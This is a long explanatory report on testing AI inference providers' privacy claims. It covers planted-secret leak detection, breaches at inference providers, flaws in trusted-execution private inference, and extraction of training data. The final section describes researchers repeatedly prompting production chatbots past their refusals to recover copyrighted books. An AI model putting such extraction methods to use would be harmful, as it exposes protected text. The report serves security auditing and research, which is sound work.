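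### How a planted secret identifies a leak

Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, lists the kinds of secret Dragos used: keys to Amazon's cloud service AWS, server passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories. The researchers sent each secret to one provider in one prompt and never used it again. They also controlled the systems that would register any attempt to use a secret.

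The AWS keys were real keys to empty accounts with no legitimate users, so any login was suspicious. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that hold such keys in files that look like a careless engineer's settings. When a thief tries a key in AWS, the owner receives an alert with the thief's network address.

A planted AWS key is practically impossible to guess because its secret part has 40 characters, each with about 64 possible values, for roughly 10^72 combinations. Anyone who logs in with one must therefore have obtained it from the prompt, a copy of the prompt, or the researchers' own records.

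When an alarm goes off, the researchers know which prompt leaked and which route it took, but not where along the route it leaked. If a secret sent through router R to provider P leaks, either company could be responsible. The researchers can narrow this down by sending other secrets straight to P, and through R to another provider, Q. If the secrets sent straight to P leak and those sent to Q do not, the fault lies with P or with a company to which P quietly forwards its requests. The researchers cannot always tell which by sending more prompts from outside.

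The kinds of secret also differ in how much an alarm proves.

| Planted secret | What sets off the alarm | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Web link | A person or a program opens it | A security scanner, a link preview or a search feature |
| AWS key | Someone logs in with it | A scanner that checks whether a customer has exposed a working key |
| Server password | Someone tries it on the researchers' server | Hardly any |
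| Code repository | Someone tries to download it | A programming tool that follows references automatically |

### Three providers with intruders they had not noticed

Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference providers, which it did not name. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew of the theft until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

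In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos could presumably identify the windows only from the keys that the attacker used, so "every request" partly depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Even so, an unbroken run of used keys indicates that the attacker was copying everything during those periods, because taking a random half of the requests would have left many gaps.

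The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran. A thief who had broken into the servers that run the models, or into logs of completed conversations, would not have seen those requests, so the researchers could tell that the copying took place at or near the point where requests first arrive.

The way the keys were used makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. A scanner that warns customers about exposed keys only has to check whether a key works. This attacker tested some keys within hours, listed the files in the accounts, searched them for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. On 1 November, the same attacker began using an AI-driven penetration-testing tool to confirm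 that the keys still worked.

A used key alone is not enough to tell whether an intruder or a dishonest employee used it. But Dragos also saw secrets from two of the three providers used from a single rented server. That is easier to explain by one outsider breaking into both providers than by employees of two companies happening to share a machine.

In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked ZDR. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The providers were handling real customers' prompts at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too. This is an inference, since the customers' prompts contained no planted secrets that could reveal the theft. It is a strong one, because an attacker who copies requests as they arrive can't tell which are bait until afterwards.

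### Resellers who switched on logging

Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one marketplace for AI models, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers there who undercut the others, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. Dragos does not name the marketplace or say that it belongs to OpenRouter.

The sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. In one case, a person was plainly reading the prompts. This seller, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand, and then tested several planted AWS keys from the same computer.

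The person in France tested one key that the researchers had never sent to that marketplace. They had sent it to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Even a customer who read the router's privacy terms carefully would not have known that the marketplace existed.

The researchers then traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. An unidentified system may be an ordinary relay whose owner keeps no data, but nobody can tell the customer who owns it or what the owner has promised. The Hacker News also mentions a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens, the word fragments that models process, to every prompt, so that seller was changing customers' requests as well as reading them.

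### The laboratory that opened the links

The most common alarm in the study came from the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory. Between July and October, they fetched the secret links from more than half of the planted prompts that Dragos sent to the laboratory's models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked either ZDR or "no data collection", so there was no sign that marking a request protected it. The higher share doesn't show that the systems singled out private requests, because marked and unmarked prompts may have travelled by different routes.

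Dragos also sent prompts to American companies that sell access to the laboratory's models, and the same program opened the links. Since the companies differed and the laboratory's models were the common element, the requests, or at least the links in them, were evidently being sent back to the laboratory.

Dragos did not name the laboratory in its published study, but it was soon publicly identified as the Chinese company MiniMax. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report of 22 November, describes an email in which OpenRouter warned users that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the models' answers. Four days later, Reuters reported on Dragos's findings about MiniMax, according to *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

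MiniMax had already published an explanation on 24 November. It said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter's report had identified as ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, deleted the links from its logs, and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached outsiders.

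Companies do scan links for malicious software, and an automatic program would explain why so many were opened. But for ZDR, the timing matters more than the purpose. A program that opens a link within a second of the request may be working on the prompt while the model does, and keep nothing. In 송's account, the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them, so someone must have stored them for at least 40 hours, whether a person or a program opened them.

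A stored link is only a small part of a prompt, but it may be the most sensitive part. Many services let anyone with a private link open the document behind it, so the link works like a password. By its own account, MiniMax kept and used pieces of requests that customers had marked for no retention. To defend this, it would have to argue that the terms allowed an exception for security monitoring, or that a company further up the route had promised ZDR on its behalf without its agreement.

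The scanner does not explain other observations as easily. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, the link in it appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and so concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

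That conclusion goes a little too far. Even if the security log held only links, an employee investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched it for those eight characters, found the complete link and pasted it into a chat with colleagues. This would be consistent with MiniMax's statement, but it would also mean that the log still held the link after 24 days and that people were looking at it.

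After the automatic fetching stopped on 22 October, someone using a different cloud service tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts sent to the same laboratory's models. A scanner checking links for malware would not ordinarily need to copy source code. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that MiniMax has not commented on the Feishu chat or the attempted downloads. It also mentions unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but the researchers could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

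Companies in more than one country fetch links after a request. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service may index pages and revisit them, and its terms may permit this, but a customer who included a private link would still have reason to be surprised.

### What the companies did next

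On 22 November, three days after Dragos published the study, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter included some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, without proof of a violation. It wants assurances and some form of validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility. It is also adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding.

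By 1 December, OpenRouter had not said which three providers it removed. Its announcement links to notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala, but neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said that these are the three companies OpenRouter removed or the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter adds that some affected providers have posted nothing publicly.

In *Security event* (2026), published on 21 November, Together AI told customers that the incident involved a subset of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during routine software testing, Together had collected samples of prompts sent to three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's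 public projects then included a password to that repository in the published code. An intruder used the password to download the samples, which contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

Few testers would have listed this route in advance. Together says the sampling was authorised, so the copy was made deliberately, apparently as a matter of routine, and a later mistake exposed it. The samples would break a ZDR promise only if they included prompts from customers with ZDR. For everyone else, the exposure was a security failure, because the company had never told them it would keep nothing.

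Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It advised customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace it. This is more cautious than MiniMax's own account would require, but replacing a key is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of leaving a stolen one in use.

In these responses, MiniMax confirmed that it had stored and opened links from ZDR requests, and Together confirmed that an intruder had taken planted credentials. Such confirmation matters because Dragos sells security products and benefits when customers worry about their suppliers, and outsiders cannot inspect breaches at companies it does not name. The findings about the marketplace sellers depend more on Dragos's word, although the router's reported decision to stop forwarding requests supports them somewhat.

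### A broken promise and an unnoticed breach

Some of the leaks in the study support the conclusion that providers had been lying about ZDR, but others do not.

| What happened | Did the company keep a copy? | Did it break a ZDR promise? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied requests as they arrived | Not necessarily | Perhaps not, although the prompt still leaked |
| Security software stored links and opened them days later | Yes, part of the prompt | Yes, unless the terms made an exception |
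| A marketplace seller switched on logging | Yes, deliberately | Yes, if the seller or the router had promised ZDR |
| Engineers kept samples for software testing | Yes, deliberately | Only for customers who had ZDR |

In the first case, the provider may have deleted every prompt on time. ZDR limits what the provider keeps, but an intruder can copy requests as they arrive. If the customer's contract separately promises to keep intruders out, the provider broke that promise.

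ZDR can still reduce the damage. Suppose a customer sends 100 prompts a day to a provider that keeps prompts for 30 days, and an intruder has full access for ten days before anyone notices. The intruder can take the 3,000 prompts already stored and the 1,000 that arrive during the break-in. If the provider really keeps nothing, the intruder gets only the 1,000. Preventing three-quarters of the loss is a good reason to ask for ZDR, but a customer who took the promise to mean "nobody else will ever see this" would have been badly misled.

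The distinction also affects what a provider should do after an alarm. Deleting logs and rewriting the retention policy make sense if the cause is a forgotten logging system, but they won't stop an intruder who is copying live traffic. A provider that honestly reports finding no stored prompts has not ruled out an intruder, since it may have looked only where it stores data.

### Leaks that set off no alarm

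As in the Larch test, a copied secret triggers no alarm unless someone uses it. A thief who collects prompts for the business plans in them may ignore the passwords. A company that secretly keeps prompts to train a model has no need to use the passwords either. Detecting that requires a different test, in which testers look for planted text in the trained model's output.

The two million prompts were also spread over many services, so the 3/n bound for any one provider depends on how many prompts that provider received.

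How long a tester watches also matters. The earliest of the delayed link fetches that OpenRouter described to its users came after 40 hours, so a tester who had stopped after 24 hours would have missed them all. The link in the Feishu chat surfaced after more than three weeks. Somebody who steals a key today may try it next year, so the researchers could still receive alarms from prompts they sent in July.

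Regular testing of the kind OpenRouter plans would catch some of these late alarms, but it also gives thieves and dishonest providers practice at evading the tests. Thieves who know about the bait can learn to leave suspicious keys alone, and a dishonest provider could try to recognise test accounts and handle their prompts more carefully. Testers will have to keep changing both the secrets and the test accounts. Otherwise, a month without alarms may mean only that the people reading the prompts have become more careful.

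## Testing claims that hardware keeps prompts private

Customers who do not want to rely on a promise about storage can look for a provider that is technically unable to read their prompts. Companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell this as "private inference". The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that even its operator should not be able to read, and customers can check part of this setup from their own computers. On its product page *Private Inference*, Phala calls the resulting privacy "a property of the build, not a promise".

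In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI disclosed break-ins in which intruders could read customers' requests. The same month, a researcher reported that Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could read customers' encrypted answers. None of these cases involved a fault in the protected hardware.

### How a customer checks a distant machine

A TEE is meant to protect readable text while the processor works on it. A design paper that Anthropic published lists three properties a TEE should have: even the core of the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

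1. The provider starts the protected machine. While the software loads, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone had changed a single character of the code.
2. Inside the TEE, the software generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which decrypts those messages and never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and ties it to the public key. Certificates from the chip maker, such as Intel or AMD, let others verify the signature.
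4. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the provider's published code. It should also check that the report includes a random number it has just sent, since an attacker could otherwise present an old report.
5. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it. Resellers and routers along the way can pass the message on but cannot read it.

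Engineers call the signing and checking of this report remote attestation. The machine that decrypts the prompt often passes it to another machine that runs the model. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) explains how the first machine can check the next one by requiring a report from it before forwarding anything. Customers do not see this second check, but they can rely on it if they have verified the code that performs it.

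A passed check shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is harmless, that the provider configured it correctly, or that every prompt goes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of an approved program that returns the right answer but also logs the prompt outside the TEE. The program's fingerprint would match because the logging is part of the approved code.

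The customer also needs a trustworthy fingerprint to compare with. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that if the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program with the same result, customers can calculate the fingerprint themselves and read the code behind it. If the program is secret, they have to take the fingerprint from the vendor, and a match shows only that the vendor's unknown program is running. The basic measurement also describes the machine at start-up, so it misses software and settings loaded or changed later unless the designers also measure those.

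### What outside auditors found in Meta's design

Apple deals with unknown fingerprints by publishing them. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple enters every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests, in a public log. Users' devices communicate only with machines whose fingerprints match the log, so Apple would have to log an altered build publicly before using it to spy on a customer. Apple has also released a virtual research environment in which outsiders can test its claims. According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, OpenAI and Anthropic have published design papers, and OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference.

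WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but an AI model needs readable text to summarise a conversation. Meta therefore built a system that processes these messages in TEEs with AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, and had the security firm Trail of Bits review it before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Because of four of these issues, a machine could have produced a valid attestation report without being private.

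| Gap | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the fingerprint | A Meta insider could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint | The system now rejects dangerous settings |
| The fingerprint left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | The host could have invented devices with access to protected memory | The machine verifies the tables' signatures as it starts |
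| The check relied on the firmware's own statement of its security updates | Outdated, compromised firmware could have passed as up to date | The user's software reads the update level from a certificate signed by AMD |
| Reports contained no random number from the user | An attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server | Each report includes a random number from the user's connection |

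Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four before launch. It left eight minor ones open and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems lay in the implementation, not in the idea of a trusted execution environment, and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

The audit is good evidence for the version that Trail of Bits reviewed, because the auditors had the vendor's cooperation, published what they found, and reported which repairs were incomplete. It also gives reason to be wary of systems that have had no such review, since this one was carefully designed by one of the world's largest technology companies and still had eight serious security flaws shortly before launch.

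Trail of Bits thinks negative testing would have caught many of the issues. In a negative test, the tester deliberately makes a component misbehave. For private inference, the tester can give the customer's software a wrong fingerprint, an old report, or a report from a processor that lacks security updates. The software should refuse to send the prompt in every case. If it sends one, its approval of the real service is weak evidence that the service is secure.

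### Phala's server in bypass mode

Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after Dragos's study with planted secrets, according to Miller, who audits private inference as a volunteer. Phala offers only TEE-based inference, so its customers might have expected their prompts to stay hidden even from an intruder. But the server involved was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets engineers work without the full protection. The intruder had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE.

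Miller argues that a TEE, "used properly", should have stopped the theft, and Kang likewise reports that the hardware functioned as designed. That may absolve the chip makers, but it does not absolve Phala, because its customers bought a service, not a chip. If every breach were classified as improper use of the TEE, no breach could disprove the security claim, which is the kind of problem Herley warned about.

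Similar problems were visible earlier. Miller says that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported production traffic passing through Phala software left in bypass mode. In May 2026, Miller's public dashboard *Is private inference real yet?* listed a related weakness in Phala models sold through the RedPill service. Every model with a Phala label started from a development version of the operating system, and a start-up script could give the operator a remote login with full control of the machine. A production version without the login existed, but Phala had not switched to it. The dashboard does not establish that the intruder used this weakness in November.

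The attestation reports correctly identified the development version of the software, which gave the operator access. Two of the models passed the dashboard's checks of the processor's signature, the graphics chip and the configuration. A customer who checked only for a valid signature and a matching fingerprint would have accepted the software.

In June, an attacker had also used a flaw in Phala's management interface to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). The script may have read passwords and other settings after the machines decrypted them. In both June and November, intruders used a system outside the TEE to reach data that customers expected the TEE to protect.

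These incidents are weak evidence that TEE providers are less secure than others, because they involve only one company in a sample of three removals. Miller notes that TEE providers seem overrepresented in that sample, since together they carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

### NEAR AI and flawed software inside the TEE

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion that happened while the company's hardware privacy protection was on. On 8 November, an intruder ran code on one of its servers and could have observed the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode. The intruder got in through SGLang, an open-source program that NEAR uses to run its models. SGLang runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), where it has to read prompts to answer them, so code that an intruder runs there can read them too. NEAR acknowledged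 that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

NEAR's report attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang, while Miller places more of the responsibility on NEAR. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model can also run new code. Its designers meant operators to protect this function with a password, but NEAR's published settings never included one. NEAR also had a separate program that was supposed to block outside requests to the function, but a bug let one through. If Miller is right, fixing SGLang alone would not have corrected the missing password or the bug in NEAR's program.

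The intruder then moved beyond the server. NEAR confirmed that the intruder stole account details for about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE. It found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations in its chat product. It replaced its passwords and keys, and notified the people whose accounts or agents the intruder had reached.

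That leaves out anyone whose confidential request was on the server that day. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) reports that NEAR has not said whether it contacted them. NEAR also has not said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's AI assistant, which uses a TEE run by NEAR for one of its models.

An attestation check would not have warned the affected users. The server had loaded the flawed code that NEAR published, so an accurate report would have matched that code. Publishing the code did let outsiders read the settings and see that the password was missing, and some did so months before the attack.

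### Weak links between the customer and the machine

Venice resells models that run on other companies' protected machines. For its encrypted mode, Venice promises that "only the TEE can decrypt" a customer's prompts. That promise doesn't cover the answers, which the machine must encrypt with a key belonging to the customer. In the format that Venice uses, this key is sent unencrypted alongside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. A researcher who goes by KTibow reported in November that an insider, or an intruder on Venice's servers, could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers, as Miller describes.

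Venice's sentence about prompts could be literally true but still misleading, because an answer often repeats much of the question. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could covertly add an instruction for the model to repeat the whole conversation. Miller does not report that anyone has exploited either weakness. An exchange of keys need not leave a trace that a customer would notice, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

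In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a more general problem with attested connections, in the way a customer's software links the hardware's report to the encrypted channel that carries the prompt. An attacker can let the customer verify a genuine machine and then silently divert the connection to a compromised one, because the check covers the server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven methods of linking the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

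Meta's WhatsApp system was among those affected. Trail of Bits had found that Meta's reports could be replayed, and Meta had fixed this by including a random number from each connection. The fix stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but not necessarily from obtaining a fresh one from a genuine machine and passing it on. Meta's case shows that a successful audit and a sensible repair can still leave a closely related attack open. A standards group is now using formal verification to examine new designs, so the weakness may not be permanent.

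### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

A provider that promises to protect prompts even from itself has to account for staff who can physically reach the servers. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an attack on the memory protection in Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack requires control of the server's software and brief physical access. The attacker inserts a small circuit board, which costs less than $200 to build, between the processor and a memory module.

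The protected memory is encrypted, but the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is current. Suppose a memory cell holds an encrypted 5 and the processor tries to replace it with a 7, but the circuit board makes the memory discard the new value. When the processor next reads the cell, it gets the old 5, which still decrypts correctly, so it detects no error. The researchers suppressed carefully chosen updates on an Intel system, which let them read another machine's protected memory.

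They also overwrote the measurement that a protected machine uses to prove what it has loaded. A machine under the attacker's control could then pass the customer's check, and the customer would encrypt a prompt to it, believing it was running approved software. The researchers demonstrated some of their results, including reading a victim's memory, only in Intel's default protection mode.

Bednar argues that breaking the trust in a TEE requires either a security bug or a chip maker's active collusion, and that Intel would not risk its reputation to help a small AI provider cheat. The point about collusion is persuasive, but DDRop works without Intel's help. The designers left out the check for the latest value so that the protection could cover the large memories of cloud servers, and customers cannot add the check themselves.

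How much physical attacks matter depends on the threat model. A dishonest operator can insert a circuit board, which a remote intruder cannot do, because the operator already controls the software and owns or rents the machines. Meta has responded to physical attacks by restricting which processors its system trusts and publishing the identities of authorised machines. This makes it harder to substitute a machine from elsewhere, but does not protect an authorised machine from someone with physical access to it. Xie's group and Imamura both exclude physical attacks from their security claims, which makes those claims clearer than a product page that promises privacy from everyone.

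### What encrypted traffic still gives away

An eavesdropper can learn about an encrypted chat without breaking the encryption. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so anyone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each piece. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed with an attack they named Whisper Leak that these patterns can be enough to recognise the chat's topic. OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies responded by adding random filler to streamed answers, which makes the sizes less informative.

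A TEE does not hide the length or timing of messages, because they still have to leave the machine. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) names attacks based on the time a model takes to generate each token as a specific risk for language models in TEEs. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that handles prompts inside a TEE, and define its confidentiality only for pairs of messages that produce the same visible traffic. Their claim therefore does not cover an observer who tells two prompts apart by their length or by the timing of their answers. Adding filler and evening out the timing would extend the claim, but would mean sending more data or making users wait.

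### How auditors work, and what they miss

Auditors of private inference collect the hardware's reports and compare them with the public source code. They then look for ways the operator could change what runs on the machine, or what it can reach, without changing the reports.

A program can do part of this testing. Miller's dashboard requests fresh reports from providers every day and checks them automatically. In May 2026, only one of the 22 models it listed passed every check that applied to it, although several of the others failed because the server did not respond or no longer offered the model. The dashboard carries a warning that a pass does not imply private inference from end to end. For example, the model that passed belonged to Venice's encrypted mode, in which KTibow later found the exposed key.

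Human volunteers had reviewed the same Venice code four times since March without noticing the flaw. Miller wrote one of the reviews and Bednar two. Reviewers who read the same code with the same questions in mind tend to overlook the same things, so four such reviews may provide little more assurance than one. If the reviews were independent and each had an even chance of catching the flaw, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen.

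Bednar's reviews were far from superficial. In a post on the social network Nostr in August, signed Juraj (2026), he listed several gaps in Venice's service:

- The operator could have installed a key for a remote login, and the report would not have shown it.
- Nobody had measured the software on the final machine, the one that runs the model, so it could have logged prompts.
- If the final machine failed its check, the system recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway.
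- The protected machine compiled its program at start-up using stored files that the fingerprint did not cover.

He nevertheless concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts", and thought the remaining risk lay with Phala, which operates the protected machines. Three months later, KTibow's warning about inserted instructions undercut his conclusion about Venice.

The auditors who came closest to preventing a breach work for teemoon, which makes an app for using NEAR AI. They had reviewed every version of NEAR's software since July. In August they noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only one program separated those functions from the internet. They did not notice that one of the functions could run code, or that the separating program had a bug. They wrote that they "recorded the open door and missed both" steps of the attack. Each finding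 probably looked tolerable on its own, but the combination was dangerous.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, an open-source framework that both Phala and NEAR AI rely on. Volunteers can read whatever is public, but nobody pays them to trace every path through the software.

In a larger comparison, Kang's group audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the service was running a different model from the one the customer had approved. In others, verification did not check the settings that control how the model generates text, or lacked evidence that the processor and the graphics chip had worked on the same request. Not all of these failures threaten privacy. Bednar observes that a substituted model gives worse answers but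 does not by itself leak what the user typed. On 5 May 2026, a strict checking program caught such a substitution when a NEAR AI service answered with a Qwen model although the customer had asked for DeepSeek.

None of these audits included an estimate of how many flaws the auditors would normally catch. Xie and colleagues measured this on a small scale with a positive control, in which they planted ten violations of their router's security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. The detection rate for a full inference service could be much lower, because the part of the router that handles readable prompts has only 851 lines of code and planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones.

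Imamura proposes making audits verifiable by running the auditing program inside a TEE, where it would examine a vendor's secret source code and produce a signed certificate of the result. A second certificate would show that the vendor's running program was built from the same code. Customers could then learn that the program had passed a certain test without seeing its code. Imamura built a working prototype with a simple security scanner for Python programs. How much a certificate shows still depends on the test used. A vendor could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

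### What Kang's group has proved

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every way a program can run, instead of searching for flaws. On 7 December 2026, Kang presented two systems that apply it to zero data retention (ZDR). Kang's motive was the gap between what contracts promise and what software does, and he cites Notion's disclosure that Fireworks AI had retained data despite a contractual commitment to ZDR.

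The first system, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Its proof establishes that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the response returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. Suppose Alice sends a medical record and Bob uses the same server afterwards. The model keeps intermediate results in working memory while it writes. If the program mistakenly reads results left over from Alice's request while answering Bob, her data could influence his answer, even though the program reads only memory it is allowed to use. Verity's proof rules this out for successful responses. It also covers the controls on how the system starts new processes and reuses private memory.

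The other system, Bastion, uses an existing program without modifying it: llama2.c, a compact program for running Llama 2 models. Kang's group proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one designated private pipe, a channel to another program. The proof holds for any numbers the model contains, as long as they follow the supported layout of the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. It does not establish that the model's answers are correct. The program that reads from the pipe determines what happens to the text next.

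These proofs concern only software. To keep a customer safe, the hardware must also isolate the program and report its identity correctly, and the customer's software must check that report before sending anything. The mathematical description used in the proof must also match how the program behaves. A proof could therefore have prevented only some of the failures of 2026.

| Failure | Could a proof about the software have prevented it? |
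|---|---|
| Phala's bypass mode | Not by itself, because the customer's software would also have to refuse a machine in that mode |
| The intruder at NEAR AI | Yes, if the proof had covered the administrative functions and the program guarding them |
| Venice's exposed key | Yes, if it had covered the delivery of answers to the right customer, as Verity's does |
| DDRop | No, because the proof relies on the hardware that DDRop breaks |
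| Traffic patterns | Only if it had also limited what the size and timing of messages reveal |

Both proofs concern small systems, while Anthropic's design paper puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The number of parameters may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof already holds for any parameter values. The software is harder to verify because a commercial service answers many customers at once, spreads a model over several graphics chips, and relies on large programs such as SGLang that keep changing. Each new version needs a valid proof. A provider could start with the parts that handle readable prompts and keep them small, as Xie's group did with its router, so that there is less to prove.

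## Testing claims that a model does not reveal its training data

Encryption and protected hardware can hide a prompt while a model answers it, but they do not stop a vendor from later training a model on that prompt or limit what strangers could then learn from the trained model. Vendors make four different promises about training data, and buyers often treat them as one.

| Claim | What it leaves open | What would refute it |
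|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on your data" | Whether the model learned the same text from someone else's copy | Proof that the model learned something that existed only in your data |
| "We anonymised the data" | Whether the remaining details still identify somebody | A training record that someone can link to a person |
| "The model cannot repeat its training data" | Whether others can tell that the vendor used a record | One training passage that someone gets the model to reproduce |
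| "We trained with differential privacy" | How strong the protection is, if the vendor gives no parameters | An attack that succeeds more often than the stated parameters allow |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. One vendor might train a model on customers' emails after removing the names, and the model might never quote an email. Another might keep its promise not to train on a newspaper's archive, but its model might still recite one of the articles because it was trained on a copy from another website.

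### Getting a model to repeat its training data

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts a text as memorised when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. An output filter can prevent regurgitation, but the memorised text stays in the model's weights, and another method may recover it.

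Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, describe the usual test. The tester takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and an exact match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the test misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the measured chance of an exact continuation was zero, but the chance of a continuation that differed by at most five edits was 86 percent.

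Commercial chatbots are harder to test this way, because their developers have trained them to answer questions instead of continuing a text, and often to refuse requests for copyrighted passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied only the opening of a book, asked for the rest in instalments, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs gave these results:

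| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The table is not a ranking of the models, because their settings differed. Most of the experiments on the thirteen books recovered no more than 10 percent of a book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. The attack was also cheap. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, puts the cost at $2.44 for the Gemini run and $55 to $135 per book for the Claude runs.

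These percentages do not carry over to the much newer models vendors have since released, but there is more recent evidence that leading models still memorise training data. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

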